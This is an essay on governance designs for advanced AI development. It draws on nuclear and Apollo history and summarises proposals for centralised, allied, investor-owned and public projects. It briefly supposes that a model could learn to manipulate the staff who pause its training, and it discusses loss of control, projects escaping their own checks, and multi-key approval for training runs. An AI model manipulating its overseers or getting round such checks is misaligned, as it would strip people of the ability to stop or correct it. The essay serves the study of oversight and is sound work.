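In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for the future of the Manhattan Project. It would have put a part-time commission in charge, allowed serving officers to hold its top posts, and set long prison terms for leaks. General Groves supported the bill, and Oppenheimer did too at first. Many other scientists thought the Army would keep control through the commission, and they lobbied against the bill until it stalled. Congress instead passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, made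 up of five civilians, took over the laboratories, factories and bombs.

Moving the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission gave objectors a better hearing. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. Groves had been able to hold back Szilard's petition in 1945, but this objection reached the president because the objectors no longer worked for the Army. Truman overruled the objectors in January 1950.

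Civilian control did much less to reduce secrecy. Under the 1946 law, information about making bombs was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. In April 1947 an official at the commission told staff to classify any document about radiation experiments on people that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Lewis Strauss, a later chairman of the commission, gave the public the false story about the wind at Castle Bravo. In 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, after charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

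The US nuclear arsenal grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 1,000 in 1953. Civilians also had their own reasons to overlook danger. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, later had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

### The Apollo programme and the fire of 1967

Apollo was also a race with the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy had set a deadline of the end of the 1960s, but a civilian agency ran it largely in public. The 1958 law that created NASA required it to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work.

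On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, the cabin contained a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. An investigating board, made up mostly of NASA employees, reported about ten weeks later. It never found the exact source of the spark, but it published detailed criticism of the design and workmanship. NASA then fitted a hatch that opened in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. The first crewed flight, planned for February 1967, was delayed until October 1968, but NASA still met Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon.

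NASA did not disclose everything willingly. In 1965 the programme's director, Samuel Phillips, had sent the spacecraft's manufacturer a harsh review of its work. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at a hearing after the fire, NASA resisted releasing it, but a congressman made a copy public that spring. Phillips was an Air Force general on loan to NASA, so his being a military officer seems to have mattered less than the rules he worked under.

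The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid a similar accident until 1986. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in March 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. An honest report might not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, because American researchers had already had oxygen fires and NASA had enough information to recognise the danger.

An AI programme could adopt Apollo's public investigation more easily than its general openness, because a thief can copy a model much more easily than a Saturn V rocket. An open programme also doesn't rule out a secret one. During Apollo, the government ran its spy satellites through a separate agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence it didn't admit until 1992. A president could likewise set up a classified AI laboratory alongside an open civilian one.

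### Seven safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should, but proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts.

The first gets bad news to the project's leaders. Technical teams would report to them at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take their case to a panel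 outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else argue it.

The second is a set of rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The project would also stop at fixed points, such as before training, before its own staff used the model, and before the model gained access to new systems. It could continue only if the developers presented a convincing safety case.

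The third safeguard is a civilian-led board of technical experts that would judge those safety cases. It is probably the most important one, because Congress would give the board legal power to forbid a training run or an internal use of a model. The safety board for nuclear weapons plants has no such power. An internal Pentagon rule wouldn't be enough, since Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

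Fourth, auditors inside the project would look for weaknesses in its safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Neither group would manage the risks it assessed. Fifth, one of the Department of Energy's laboratories would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as controls built into chips. Its staff would need less strict clearances than the main project's staff and could work with foreigners. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions.

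The sixth safeguard is an intelligence office to track China's progress and plan for crises, including the theft of a model or an attempted coup inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the office to be separate from the developers, who would have a motive to exaggerate how close China was. The US Air Force had a similar motive to exaggerate when it estimated Soviet missile numbers.

The last is a limit on how much AI is allowed to speed up the project's research. If automation made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing the work, and few organisations could hire that many qualified reviewers.

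Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI, because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system much more capable than today's. This is a serious difficulty for her design, because a government would probably start such a project to beat China, and her board would tell it to wait. She wants the board to consider only technical safety, but admits that worries about competitors could affect how much risk its members accept.

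The board is also only as independent as its members. She wants large majorities for decisions that may be irreversible. In an invented example, a board of five considers a model that is in fact unsafe, and each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of approving it. A simple majority would approve it about 16 per cent of the time. If approval needs four votes, the chance falls to

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 3 per cent

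If the president replaced three members with people who always voted yes, the chance would rise to 51 per cent. He might well try, since in June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of her models for choosing the board. The commissioner, Christopher Hanson, said he was given no cause.

### A partnership with allies

Taking over the board would be less useful in Belfield's partnership of companies, the United States and its allies, because foreign governments would be watching too. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the American company Lockheed Martin builds the jet for a group of countries that shared the cost. The partners would begin with one jointly funded computing cluster and one frontier model. If that went well, they would build larger ones and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

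He ranks this design against a private project and a national one.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure against theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids racing | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These are one researcher's judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. He argues that a rival might fear an American president secretly ordering a surprise attack with advanced AI, but that it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join such a plan without anyone finding out. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run was due and what tests it had passed, and they could share an edited version of this information with China.

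But Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies. The allies' real power would be to leave, taking their money, engineers and chipmaking equipment. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might not dare to leave, since they rely on American protection.

In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to share work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the 1946 law, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. To avoid a similar break, an AI partnership would need a treaty, or at least a law, so that Congress knew what had been agreed.

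### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development with companies, an approach he calls "basically the status quo" with improvements. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the companies while promising not to seize them. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 moved one lab closer to this model.

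The company and the government could each block a dangerous step, whereas a Manhattan Project would need only the government's approval. Bostrom also hopes that Chinese investors with a stake in an American company would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He suggests one country might own up to 20 per cent, but concedes that shares wouldn't be enough today to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

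He also argues, using the Gini coefficient, that the model is fairer than nationalisation. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction f of the world's people share something equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of humanity, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

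The comparison is better evidence about who gets the profits than about who controls the company. In one of his illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000. Founders who held just 1 per cent of all shares would then have

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) = 91 per cent

of the votes if everyone else held ordinary ones. He says the numbers are only for illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders have usually wanted the opposite. On the other side, he doubts that Americans would really share control of a nationalised project. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman, as vice president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died.

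The promise not to seize the company is the weakest part, because a government that believed AGI would decide a war would be strongly tempted to break it. Hegseth has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments switch off the American ones if Washington broke the promise. The Pentagon would see such a switch as a vulnerability that saboteurs could exploit.

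He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would still have the incentive to cut back on safety that appears in the race models. He also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very fast, so officials might have to work inside the company. Being there would let them react sooner, but the more closely they worked with its managers, the less independent the two vetoes would be.

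### Public AI for civilian purposes

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the government own and run data centres, models and applications with its own expert staff, alongside the private labs. They would also regulate the private industry somewhat like a utility. For example, a chipmaker or cloud company might be barred from also developing models, and would have to serve all customers on equal terms.

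They worry mainly about dependence on private companies. Their example is Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network lets him affect American policy in a war. A government with its own models could do without a supplier that refused its terms, and its experts could better judge what the labs were selling. That expertise would also help with safety, because regulators are harder to mislead when their colleagues have trained large models.

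This design doesn't require the state to reach AGI first, so officials would have less reason to hurry. It also leaves private labs racing each other, and keeping up with them would be expensive. A Department of Energy programme that Sitaraman and Pascal call a step in the right direction had a budget request of $455 million, less than half a per cent of the cost of one of the $100 billion clusters that Aschenbrenner predicted.

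They expect public AI to receive more oversight from Congress, courts and the press than private labs do. That is plausible for a system that helps veterans claim benefits, but they also want public AI to serve defence and intelligence, where officials could classify it. The civilian purpose therefore matters as much as the public ownership. They also want AI companies to be mostly American-owned where national security is at stake, whereas Bostrom thinks foreign owners would make conflict less likely.

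| Design | Owner | Secrecy | Main checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military programme | The state | Classified | The president and a few members of Congress | The safety staff work for the agency that wants the system |
| Today's labs | Shareholders | Trade secrets, some disclosure | Courts, regulators, customers | Rivalry, and limits that are mostly voluntary |
| Centralised project with the seven safeguards | The state | Mostly classified | A binding civilian board and staff who can pause work | A president may replace the board |
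| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | Strict, but shared among allies | Allies can object or leave | Washington still decides |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Trade secrets, more disclosure if listed | Company and government can each say no | The government may break its promise |
| Public AI | The state, beside private labs | Mostly open if it stays civilian | Congress, courts, press | Private labs keep racing |

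### The case against any government control

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects both full nationalisation and milder forms such as government shareholdings. It argues that officials would choose which firms and methods succeed, and companies would compete for political favour rather than for customers. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes. In the late 1970s its chairman, Alfred Kahn, concluded that the board protected the airlines it regulated, and he helped to abolish it.

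The R Street Institute's argument about power is more relevant to catastrophe. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing a plant in Illinois. The institute warns that officials could likewise use a shareholding in an AI company to influence its models' answers. Even a small stake might help a president get favourable treatment from a system that millions of people rely on.

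The institute doesn't discuss loss of control, which limits its argument considerably. It predicts that state ownership would make AI stagnate, but people who fear that labs are moving too fast might welcome some stagnation, provided China didn't pull ahead. The institute accepts general regulation as an alternative. Airlines are a helpful example here too, because Congress deregulated fares and routes but kept federal safety rules, and flying continued to get safer.

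### Could a programme ignore its own checks?

Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought asked what would stop a very powerful project from breaking its rules. A president with a working superintelligence might disregard a board's vote, and the board would have no police to enforce it. This objection is strongest late in a project, when the system is useful enough to help its owner prevail over the board.

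Private labs have the same problem, and in some ways it is worse. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, and it needed nobody's permission. A president would need Congress to agree to repeal a board's legal powers. A law is therefore harder for a government project to escape than a promise is for a company, until the project becomes strong enough to defy the law.

A better design would require other people's approval for the project to continue. Under most existing arrangements, the developer can carry on while someone who sees a danger tries to persuade the authorities to intervene. If a training run needed a fresh vote to continue, it would stop during any delay. Belfield describes a technical version, in which chips start a large run only after several parties have each approved it with a cryptographic key. Congress, an allied government and the safety board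 could each hold a key. The engineers might eventually find a way round this, but they would have to do it deliberately, and more people would be able to notice.

The people responsible for a safeguard may weaken it themselves if they fear it will slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes protecting its Minuteman nuclear missiles to eight zeros so that entering them would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

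### What might survive a war

A defence-run programme could adopt most of these features. The ones that delay it least would probably last longest. The laboratory working on treaty verification could stay open during a war because it would be separate from the main project and wouldn't slow it down. A rule letting any engineer pause a run for an hour would probably also remain formally in place, but fewer people would use it once colleagues started calling a pause disloyal.

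A safety office with its own legal authority has a reasonable chance of staying effective in a crisis if Congress creates it beforehand. The Navy's submarine and reactor programmes kept their strict rules during the Cold War, but following those rules didn't risk losing a war. A wartime president would be more likely to replace the head of the office, or leave the post empty, than to ask Congress to abolish the office.

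A government could easily set up intelligence about the enemy that is independent of the developers, but the developers may still end up in charge of it. Groves ran the Manhattan Project and also oversaw the Alsos mission, which investigated the German bomb project. The programme would probably stop sharing safety failures with outside researchers early in a war, because each report might help the enemy. A limit on automated research seems even less likely to last, since a government that believed it was losing would want the extra speed most of all.

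Congress could also give a civilian body custody of the model weights, so that the armed forces would have to ask before using a new system. Truman upheld a similar rule for atomic bombs in 1948 by refusing to hand them over to the military. But in April 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the arsenal.
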